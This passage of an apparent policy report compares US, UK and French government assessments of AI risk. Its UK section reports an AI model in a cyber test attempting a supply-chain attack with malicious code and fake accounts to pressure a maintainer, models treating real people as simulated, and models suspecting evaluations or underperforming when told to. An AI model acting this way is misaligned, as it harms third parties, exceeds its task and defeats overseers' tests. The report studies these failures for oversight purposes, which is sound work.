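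With evidence missing on both sides, Harris and colleagues argued that a plan needs a wide margin of safety because the risks are severe, uncertain and irreversible. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who advised the Biden White House, had rejected that kind of reasoning the year before. He saw no science in claims about extinction and thought governments should deal with the harms people already suffer. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology took a position in between. He doubted that human-level AI was near and wanted more attention to bias, deepfakes and disinformation, but he thought the five lines of effort contained good ideas, especially on securing the supply chain. One can agree with him without settling the argument about extinction, since a country has other reasons to stop the theft of its best AI models.

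Other critics focused on the authors' prior views. The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out that Edouard Harris had written on the forum LessWrong about the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI pursues a trivial goal with disastrous results. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* connected him to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has made AI risk one of its main causes. The article cited his years on LessWrong and a past collaboration with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. It acknowledged that the nature of the collaboration was unclear and that Harris denied being an effective altruist.

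Gladstone replied that it had taken no outside funding and had no ties to any organisation with a stake in the result. Jeremie Harris said that the State Department had wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". The reply addressed money, but the critics were mostly objecting to the brothers' beliefs. The brothers held firm views on AI risk well before the tender and had founded the company because of them. Officials who had attended the briefings knew this, but members of the public who read "State Department report" in a headline did not. The Daily Beast weakened its case by describing its targets as people who believe that AI will become conscious, because Gladstone's argument does not depend on consciousness. Gladstone argues that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, whether or not it feels anything.

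Supporters of open-source AI objected to the proposal on weights. William Falcon, chief executive of the open-source company Lightning AI, argued that closed models were more likely to cause a catastrophe. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "overall massively positive for the world" and that the team had looked hard for an alternative. The team settled on the proposal because a user can cheaply strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the developer can't take the model back.

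Greg Allen, of the think tank CSIS, had some sympathy with the worry about open models but asked whether the open-source community would move to Europe. American law would not apply there. Gladstone's fifth line of effort, on international law, in effect addresses this problem, but it is the slowest part of the plan. For some years, a ban on open models could therefore drive developers abroad without making the models scarcer. Allen also thought it "extremely unlikely" that the government would ban training above a threshold unless some outside shock changed its approach.

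### The super PAC

On the day the plan came out, Beall, one of its three authors and until recently Gladstone's chief executive, launched a super PAC called Americans for AI Safety with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Beall and Steinhauser hoped to raise millions of dollars and to get an AI safety law through Congress by the end of 2024.

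When VentureBeat asked about the timing, Jeremie Harris said that the PAC was entirely independent of Gladstone and that the firm had no part in deciding when it would launch. This may well be true, but Beall could still have chosen the date because he knew when the plan would appear. He plainly saw a connection, since he praised Gladstone's "academic paper" and added that "now, the real work begins".

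The plan and Beall's campaign for it became public on the same morning, which makes it hard to present the plan as neutral analysis. An adviser may campaign for his own advice, and the State Department already had its report by then. But Beall must have been thinking about the PAC while he was still an author or very soon afterwards, and readers of the plan had no way of knowing that.

Congress passed no such law in 2024. Steinhauser now runs the Alliance for Secure AI. ArcaMax reported that in June 2026 he praised a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, for its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its limits on state laws.

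### What became of the proposals

The bureau had ordered the report to help it decide whether to monitor AI alongside nuclear and biological threats. That decision would be the most direct sign of the report's influence, but the State Department did not answer TIME's question about it. No publicly known law or official statement credits Gladstone with a measure, so there is no documented case of the government adopting a main proposal because of the report, though several of the proposals closely resemble federal policies.

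| Gladstone's proposal | Closest federal step by December 2026 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AI Observatory | Evaluation centre in the Commerce Department | Parallel measure |
| Interim safeguards and task force | White House demand for outside safety auditors; early government access to some models | Parallel measure |
| Preparedness, safety research and standards | Commitments in the 2025 AI Action Plan | Parallel measure |
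| Tighter chip controls | Global framework of January 2025, later rescinded | Parallel measure, then reversed |
| Licensing agency | Informal approval of releases; no statute | Agency not adopted; informal approval is a parallel measure |
| Ban on training above a compute threshold | None | Not adopted |
| Ban on publishing powerful weights | None; federal policy favours open models | Not adopted |
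| Liability and emergency powers | Bills only | Not adopted |
| International agency | None | Not adopted |

The resemblance between the Commerce Department's centre, CAISI, and Gladstone's plan is little evidence that the plan influenced policy. CAISI grew out of an AI Safety Institute that the Biden administration set up before Gladstone published its plan. The Great American AI Act would give CAISI a permanent legal basis, and DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, traced that text to an older bipartisan bill, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act.

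Licensing was also already under discussion. OpenAI was openly calling for it in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Federal policy moved away from Gladstone's recommendations in 2025. In January, the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to advanced chips. President Trump rescinded them and chose to promote American AI technology abroad, according to CNAS (2025), a security think tank. His administration's plan of July 2025, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, encourages developers to publish open models, the reverse of what Gladstone wanted. The plan also supports research on how to control and evaluate AI, and suggests exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are, a more modest form of Gladstone's on-chip monitoring.

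Bullock dates the next change in direction to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, after months in which Trump officials had dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI. The announcement looks a lot like the outside shock that Allen had said it would take, and it explains the new interest in regulation better than the two-year-old Gladstone report does. An executive order then had security agencies test models' cyber abilities against classified benchmarks. After that testing, participating developers are asked to give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Federation of American Scientists. By December a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

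The main bill in Congress was at first the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that it called for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the bill also included a power to suspend a model's development or deployment.

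The Great American AI Act sorted developers by size, with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, whereas Gladstone set its thresholds by the computation used to train a model. Revenue is easier to verify, but a well-funded start-up with no sales could train a very powerful model and stay below the threshold.

Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill of his own, but Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on theirs (Solender,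 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three proposals that stood out by early December. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte has not formally joined, is the least strict, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to Gladstone's licensing agency, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Gladstone's version was stricter because it would also have required permission to train a model.

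The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, covers more of Gladstone's list. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. CAISI could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or how much it puts into developing them. Of the three proposals, this power comes closest to Gladstone's ceiling on training, though a regulator would set the limits instead of Congress banning anything outright. None of the three would ban open weights or create an international agency.

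Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim considers its biggest problem. The more immediate obstacle is that bills lapse if they have not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

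## Britain's in-house assessments, 2023 to 2026

The US State Department paid a small firm, Gladstone AI, to interview people who worked on frontier models. The British government employs its own scientists and engineers to test the models, which gives it evidence that Gladstone AI could not get. But officials write the findings, and companies are free to stop providing their models. Britain began more conventionally, with a paper by civil servants.

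### The 2023 discussion paper

In the last week of October 2023, days before the Bletchley Park summit, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a discussion paper on frontier AI (*Captain’s Log, Stardate 2023*, a 2023 post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge). Public Sector Executive reported that the paper had three parts: a survey of the models' capabilities and risks, a report on generative AI, and a look ahead to 2030 by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers.

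The main part, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, has no named authors. It names eight reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, William Isaac of Google DeepMind, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI. According to a notice at the top, the reviewers only provided comments, and the paper represents neither their views nor government policy.

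Most of its evidence is published research, cited in more than 270 footnotes. The UK government's press release *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* also listed "intelligence assessments" among the sources, and readers cannot check those.

The part about the future, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), rests more on expert opinion. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. Seven of the people it thanked worked for Google DeepMind, including the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and IBM. The officials acknowledged that many people who expect human-level AI soon have a commercial interest in it, while independent experts generally cannot see inside the models. The consulted experts' estimates of when such AI would arrive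 ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never.

Unlike Gladstone, which turned a handful of answers into a range of probabilities, the British officials gave no probability of catastrophe and warned that surveys of AI experts can suffer from small samples, bad design and selection bias. They wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, and that many experts thought this highly unlikely. The first claim is very weak, since it is hard to rule out anything about a technology nobody has built yet, but newspapers and ministers can easily read it as a warning.

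The main paper is similarly unclear about loss of control. It says that "many experts" think it very unlikely and "many experts" think it a real possibility, so a reader can't tell whether the field splits evenly or nine to one. The wording is much firmer on nearer dangers, such as the claim that frontier AI will "almost certainly" keep making things easier for unskilled attackers. British intelligence analysts use phrases like this for set ranges of probability, and the officials may have meant it that way. A passage reproduced in Job Market Monitor's *AI capabilities and risks in UK* (2023) ranks digital harms such as fraud and cyber-attacks as the most likely and most damaging up to 2025.

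The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030, deliberately leaving out any that were mostly benign. In one, a company launches a system that seems able to do almost any mental work. Its evaluators are not sure whether their results reflect how it behaves outside the test, or whether it recognises the test and is hiding things. Government testers encountered a version of this problem in 2026.

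The main paper described safety testing as ad hoc and found little government capacity for checking models from outside. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute in the speech that accompanied the paper, so he had evidently decided, before the paper was published, to build that capacity.

### How the institute gets its models

The government renamed the new body the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that it has more than 100 technical specialists.

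No British law requires companies to show UK AISI anything, so it relies on agreements with individual companies. Anthropic, for instance, gave it snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 before release, as part of what UK AISI calls an ongoing collaboration. In May 2026 UK AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft that covers tests of dangerous capabilities and of safeguards. UK AISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download.

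A willing company can give the institute more than early access. In some cyber tests Anthropic's usual safeguards were off, so the testers could see what the model could do when nothing made it refuse. Ordinary outside researchers rarely get such access. In return, the company gets skilled people looking for weaknesses in its product, and probably some credit for letting a government test it. The institute also helps companies fix the weaknesses it finds, which is useful but makes the companies something like clients as well as subjects of its tests.

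### What the tests measure

The UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the first public account of two years of results. It covers chemistry and biology, hacking, work without human supervision, the skills a model would need to escape human control, the strength of companies' safeguards, and effects on society.

The simplest tests are sets of questions. The biology set has more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with relevant doctorates score about 38%. In 2025 the best models scored 60% higher than that, or roughly 61%. In the hacking tests, a model often has to "capture the flag", meaning break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The institute also hires specialists to get round the models' safeguards. It repeats most tasks ten times for each model, because a model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

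Uplift studies come closest to answering the question a security official would ask, which is whether AI helps people do dangerous things they could not do before. In one study, people without scientific training wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, compared with those who had only the internet (the range given, 2.8 to 7.9, is presumably the 95% confidence interval). Odds differ from probabilities, so if one in five of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that a little over half of the AI group had. A novice would also still have to carry out the instructions.

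| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks at apprentice level | 9% success, late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5%, 2023 | 60% |
| Biology questions, against people with doctorates | 40% below, 2022 | 60% above |

These figures follow the best model at each date, so they are a poor guide to the AI product an average office uses. For the self-replication figure, the institute tested models on simplified versions of the steps involved in copying themselves to other computers. Models got much better at these simplified steps, but the institute found no evidence of a model trying to copy itself on its own initiative.

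The institute's testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they tried. But two models released six months apart differed 40-fold in the expert effort this took for some kinds of harmful request, so companies can make safeguards harder to bypass.

The Trends Report found that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, UK AISI had found that the doubling had sped up and that recent models were above the earlier trend. The institute measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. That estimate assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI acknowledged that the limit, which keeps results comparable over the years, understates what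 the models can do.

The institute reasonably withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks, since they could help an attacker and a developer could train a model on them. It also pooled its results in the Trends Report and avoided comparing named models or companies. Its stated aim was to show broad trends, and nothing suggests that a company asked for this. Still, readers could not find out whose safeguards were weak, and the institute depends on the goodwill of the companies that such comparisons would have embarrassed.

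The AI Security Institute has since become more willing to name models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, in a simulated AI company as research assistants to find out whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell the simulation from real use.

### The test that reached real people

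In July 2026 the institute found that some of its own tests had gone wrong. It had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag task, with internet access to give it the tools a real attacker has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the task that affected real people and organisations. The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people's systems rely on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) recounts that the model submitted malicious code and made fake accounts to press the software's maintainer into accepting it. The institute reported that no real-world harm resulted.

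UK AISI published an incident report in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, reconsidered how it designs them, and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The episode somewhat weakened the idea that a state laboratory is a safe place to find out what a model can do. The institute deserves credit for its openness, but the two investigations published in October came from the body that ran the test and the company that made the model.

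Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). In its written reasoning, the model often concluded on bad grounds that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers therefore advised evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is a simulation.

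### When a model suspects a test

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model considers that it might be being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

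When a model often suspects it is being tested, a clean result can be much weaker evidence than the number of scenarios suggests. Suppose a model has a fault that appears in one case in a hundred, but only when it does not suspect a test. If the institute runs 1,000 scenarios and the model suspects a test in 960, only 40 can reveal the fault, and there is about a two in three chance that none will. If the model never suspected a test, 1,000 scenarios would almost certainly reveal the fault.

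That reading is pessimistic because it assumes that suspicion changes what the model does. A model may raise the possibility of a test and then behave as it would have anyway. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) distinguishes whether a model suspects a test from whether the suspicion changes its behaviour, and complains that Anthropic has published little on the second question. Anthropic's audits found that suspicion influenced a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5, but did not show whether it made the choices better or worse.

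Models may also often doubt that their surroundings are real when they are doing real work. If so, tests may predict their behaviour fairly well. The July incident suggests that this would not be very reassuring, since Mythos 5 treated real people as if they were simulated.

Tests of ability are less exposed to the problem, as long as the model is trying. The Trends Report found that models could sometimes deliberately do badly when told to, and it found no sign that they did so unprompted, but it covered only models from before November 2025. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the December findings, concluded that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

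### Access by goodwill

The institute can warn a company but can't make it delay a release, and a company that disliked the warnings could stop handing over its models. A British law could only partly fix this, because nearly all the leading developers are foreign.

The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 made members of Parliament more impatient with this arrangement. In September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also objected to Matt Clifford's new global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research, much of it on AI. He did not write any of the institute's assessments, but the case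 shows how close the government and the companies can be.

In his statement of 12 October, Narayan told the House that over the previous weeks the government had worked with the companies and with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had taken place at a gathering of AI developers at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the UN General Assembly in New York. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The need for talks suggests that Britain's access was not secure, and the mention of Washington suggests that it now depends partly on the American government too.

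In the rest of the statement, the government said it would plan how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, explore how British hardware expertise could help verify companies' claims, and use frontier AI to fix weaknesses in its own systems. Two pilots had already dealt with 1,352 such weaknesses. The government was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects essential services such as hospitals and water supplies, so that near misses involving AI would be identified and reported.

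In the accompanying press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems they could not adequately control, though he had no power to make them comply.

### The Commons report

The next day the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry. Its first session had three panels, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety concerns. The MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and finally questioned the institute and senior officials. Everyone who testified that day had worked for an AI company or for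 the government. The chair, Liam Byrne, reported afterwards that officials had admitted the government had not yet decided how or when to act.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), four weeks later and published it on 18 November. Labour, the governing party, holds seven of the committee's eleven seats, so ministers can't easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack. The MPs called the institute's work "invaluable" and pointed out that the institute is not a regulator. They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The table compares the ten gaps they identified with the government's position in October.

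| Gap identified by the committee | Government position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Nothing announced |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Access through negotiation |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Will explore verification; institute tests some models |
| Weak controls on training, containment and companies' internal use of models | Nothing announced |
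| No required safety evidence before release | Voluntary testing by the institute |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Considering near-miss reporting through the cyber bill |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Planning for emergencies; an appeal to companies |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release, such as open weights | Nothing announced |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Nothing announced |
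| Too little protection for whistleblowers | An appeal to companies to listen to their scientists |

None of the ten was already settled policy. The closest match is incident reporting, but Narayan and the committee may have had different organisations in mind. Narayan wanted to work out the details with the operators who would have to carry out the measures, presumably hospitals and utilities, since the bill concerns essential services. The committee was worried about what AI companies disclose. A water company could therefore have to report a near miss even if the developer of the model that caused it did not.

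The MPs' broader demands overlapped more with the government's own work. They wanted the government to protect the institute's access and its supply of talented staff, and ministers had just spent weeks on access. The MPs also wanted a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. Narayan had told Parliament that a taskforce under Lord Vallance, reporting to the prime minister, was leading the wider work on AI, but he did not promise such a strategy.

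The committee did not think any single law would be enough. It proposed targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also supports the duty on developers. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) argued that the law does not reach the companies that create AI systems and lets them pass liability to weaker businesses that use those systems.

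The government normally has two months to answer a committee's report, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is due around 18 January 2027. It has to respond to the recommendations but does not have to accept them. Part of the answer may come sooner, because Narayan promised to keep Parliament informed about possible changes to the cyber bill as it goes through the House of Lords.

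## The French AI commission, 2023 to 2025

In September 2023, a few weeks before Britain published its discussion paper on frontier AI, the French government asked a fifteen-member commission for advice on AI. The commission delivered its report on 13 March 2024, two days after Gladstone AI published its plan. Its members worried mainly that France would depend on systems built elsewhere, whereas Gladstone had worried that people might lose control of AI systems. The commission recommended €5 billion of public investment a year and support for open AI development, which Gladstone had wanted to restrict.

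### Six months of hearings

Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne set up the commission on 19 September and gave it six months. Its co-chairs were Philippe Aghion, an economist at the Collège de France who studies innovation and growth, and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure and used to run the mobile phone industry's trade body. *AI* (2024), the official English version of the commission's report, quotes its mandate to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". That mandate made the commission likely to see France falling behind as the main danger.

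The commission held 23 full sessions and 600 hearings, and received another 200 unsolicited approaches. That is about 24 hearings a week, so the members and their 15 rapporteurs, who do much of the research and drafting for French commissions, must have divided them up. Most members can't have heard most of the witnesses. Another 7,000 people contributed through Agora, the government's consultation app. They chose to take part, so their answers, like Gladstone's interviews, don't show how common a worry is.

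The members gave the report their "general approval", and the recommendations reflect a "majority consensus", so some members probably disagreed with some of the proposals. The chapter on method doesn't identify any dissenters or their objections. It groups the members' expertise into five fields: sovereignty and competitiveness; training, research and technology; ethics, society and creation; public service; and international affairs. AI safety is not a separate field, although several members were AI researchers.

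### How the commission judged the danger

The commissioners dealt with extinction in one sentence of their executive summary, where they wrote, without citing a study, that "today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity". This is almost certainly true of the systems of March 2024, but people who worry about extinction mostly worry about later, more capable ones. Like the British officials' statement that they could not rule out an existential threat, the commissioners' sentence is so easy to defend that it gives a minister very little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention.

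In the introduction, the commissioners argued for calm on the grounds that a language model picks each word by its probability and so does not understand what words mean. They also cited experiments in which algorithms beat 90% of human candidates on some American bar exams and diagnosed illnesses more accurately than doctors. They warned that the exam questions might have been in the training data, and that passing the bar shows less about a machine than about a person.

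These are sensible cautions about tests, but they don't settle how dangerous a model is. Someone can use a laboratory protocol from a model to do harm even if the model doesn't understand it. Britain's later virus study, in which a frontier model helped novices, supports this.

The choice of members probably mattered too. They included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and the most prominent researcher to dismiss fears that AI could cause human extinction. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio, who takes those fears seriously. If Bengio had served instead of LeCun, the commission might well have written a different sentence.

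The commissioners did take some risks seriously, including cyber-attacks, disinformation, stereotypes, leaks of confidential data and breaches of copyright. They also saw a systemic risk in a few countries or companies controlling the technology. When they warned that France could lose "control of our future", they meant losing it to other countries, not to AI systems.

According to its contents page, the commission's report spends three pages on whether people should be afraid of AI, two on whether to prepare for an AI smarter than humans, four on evaluating AI systems, and 27 on sovereignty. The summary gives costs for the whole plan, the €10 billion "France & AI" fund and an international fund for public-interest AI, but not for evaluation.

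The economic case rests on a forecast that AI could double France's annual growth and add between €250 billion and €420 billion to its GDP after ten years. Since French GDP was about €2,800 billion in 2023, this implies roughly 0.9 to 1.4 extra percentage points of growth a year. The commissioners acknowledged that gains from automation would stop once the whole economy had adopted AI. French firms could also get some of these gains by buying American software, so the €25 billion plan would not account for all of them.

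### Members with a stake in AI companies

At least four members had a direct interest in companies that build AI models. LeCun worked for Meta, and Joëlle Barral was a research director at Google DeepMind. Arthur Mensch co-founded Mistral in 2023, and Cédric O, a former digital minister, held shares in it. Others ran or advised firms that sell or use AI, including Bernard Charlès of the software company Dassault Systèmes and Luc Julia of Renault. Franca Salis-Madinier, a trade unionist, was one of the few members who spoke for workers.

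The commission appointed people in a personal capacity, for their expertise. In its chapter on method, it promises independence from the government and parliament, in a paragraph that doesn't mention companies. The chapter also doesn't mention any declaration of interests or rule on when members should leave the room. The American commissioners at least had to file confidential declarations with the government.

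The members' interests differed. The commissioners complained that three American companies, one of them Google, take 80% of the growth in French spending on cloud services, and wanted tougher competition policy. Support for open models suited Meta, which was releasing its own for free. Mistral stood to gain from nearly all the recommendations, including the investment fund, a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France, access to data, support for open models and action against its American rivals. A panel without Mistral might have recommended the same things, since they follow from the mandate, but readers cannot know whether it would have.

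Electron Libre's *The BPI's Opaque Dual Investment in Mistral AI* reported that Bpifrance, France's state investment bank, had also put money into Mistral's first two funding rounds and would not reveal how much. The second round closed in December 2023, while Mensch and O were on the commission. Mistral has since reached a valuation of $24 billion, according to Euronext's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.

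### The case of Cédric O

O was minister for digital affairs from 2019 to May 2022. For three years after leaving office, French ministers need an opinion from the ethics watchdog, the High Authority for Transparency in Public Life (HATVP), before they take a paid job in a company. HATVP's *Délibération n° 2022-189 du 14 juin 2022* (2022) let O open a consulting firm but barred him from working for or lobbying the economy, finance, local government and digital ministries until May 2025. For up to three years, he also could not lobby ministers who had served alongside him. HATVP suggested, but did not require, that he consult it before taking a stake in a digital company.

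In April 2023 O became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through this firm, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024, according to the record of a hearing at which he testified (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He therefore spent about five of the commission's six months advising the government on AI while advising Mistral on its dealings with governments. The newsletter La Lettre reported at the time that he was using his influence to keep AI models unregulated. In June 2024 the watchdog confirmed that it had opened a file on him, according to Electron Libre's *The HATVP is investigating a case against Cédric O* (2024).

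The criminal law on ministers' later jobs forbids a former minister to join or invest in a company that he supervised, signed contracts with or proposed decisions about in the previous three years, on penalty of up to three years in prison. It was unlikely to apply to O, because Mistral did not exist when he was in office. The watchdog, HATVP, used the same argument about his own planned firms in 2022 and again in its *Délibération n° 2024-222 du 27 septembre 2024* (2024), when it cleared him to run an education company.

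The conditions on lobbying were more relevant, but they covered only French ministries and former colleagues. In February 2026, Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, complained about a former digital minister who had become a shareholder in a well-known French AI company and lobbied for it in Brussels, where those conditions did not apply. He did not name O, but the description fits nobody else. It is also unclear whether sitting on a government commission counts as approaching the government, since O was invited.

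Jean Maïa, the watchdog's president, told Latombe that the case raised the question of whether his institution could enforce its conditions, and that it had just adopted a plan to monitor compliance better. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 37* (2026) also records him saying that the authority blocks fewer than 10% of moves to the private sector and attaches conditions to 75%. *Les mobilités entre les secteurs public et privé* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, had already reported that officials do little to check whether people respect such conditions and that sanctions are very rare.

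O gave his own answer under oath in May 2026. The rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that his view of the EU's AI Act had shifted when he moved from government to Mistral. He said that his positions had not changed "d'un iota" (one bit) and offered to send her quotations to prove it. He objected to the rules on general-purpose models, which he said entered the negotiations in September 2023, the month the commission began its work. Two months later, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding duties for such models.

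O argued that a law should regulate what people do with a technology. He thought the amount of computation used to train a model was no reason to impose duties on it, since the model might forecast the weather or suggest cat videos. Borrowing an example from his fellow commissioner Luc Julia, he said that nobody regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with them. Chatelain replied that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike. O also overstated the law when he told her that developers above the compute threshold must ask for authorisation. The law requires them to notify the European Commission, assess the risks and reduce them.

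O may well be sincere. He told the inquiry that he regretted a delay to the AI Act's stricter rules on products for children, although those rules would burden his new company. But people can profit from opinions they sincerely hold, and the usual remedy is to tell readers about the financial interest. His critics also saw a wider pattern. The Observatoire des multinationales, a campaign group, collected more than 500 cases of people moving between public office and private business from January 2022 to January 2025, and put O first in its list of ministers whose moves had caused an outcry.

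### The Paris summit and INESIA

President Macron made Bouverot his special envoy for the AI Action Summit, which Paris hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025, as the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu* of a later round table records. The role gave her a chance to act on her own report. The summit series had begun at Bletchley Park with a focus on safety. Governments received the first *International AI Safety Report* just before the Paris meeting, but the meeting was mostly about growth and investment.

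Of the commission's proposals, the international fund came closest to being carried out. The commission had proposed €500 million a year for free and open AI services, independent research and innovation in fields such as health. At the summit, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a foundation with $400 million in initial commitments and a goal of $2.5 billion over five years, which is close to the annual amount the commission proposed. Martin Tisné, a member of the commission, led the project. His role in both is good evidence of a connection, but it does not document that Current AI adopted the commission's proposal.

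The plan for a World AI Organization with binding standards made no progress. About sixty countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain refused, and Britain said the text did not adequately address national security. Some of the strongest complaints that France was too relaxed about risk came that week. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more attention to the security dangers of fast-improving models. Anthropic sells such models, so he too had a commercial interest, though it is not obvious that warning about their dangers helps sales.

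The commissioners had wanted France to become a pioneer in AI evaluation by organising its existing network of testing bodies. On 31 January 2025, ten days before the summit, the government announced a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA. It connects the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and PEReN, a state team that analyses digital platforms. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry steer INESIA together, and the government did not create a new legal body for it.

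INESIA looks like what the commissioners asked for. But in May 2024 France had signed a statement in Seoul on cooperation between national AI safety institutes, and it needed an institute to take part, so the government might have created one without the report. INESIA is also a lighter structure than Britain's AI Security Institute.

### What the money shows

| Recommendation | Closest step since | Result |
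|---|---|---|
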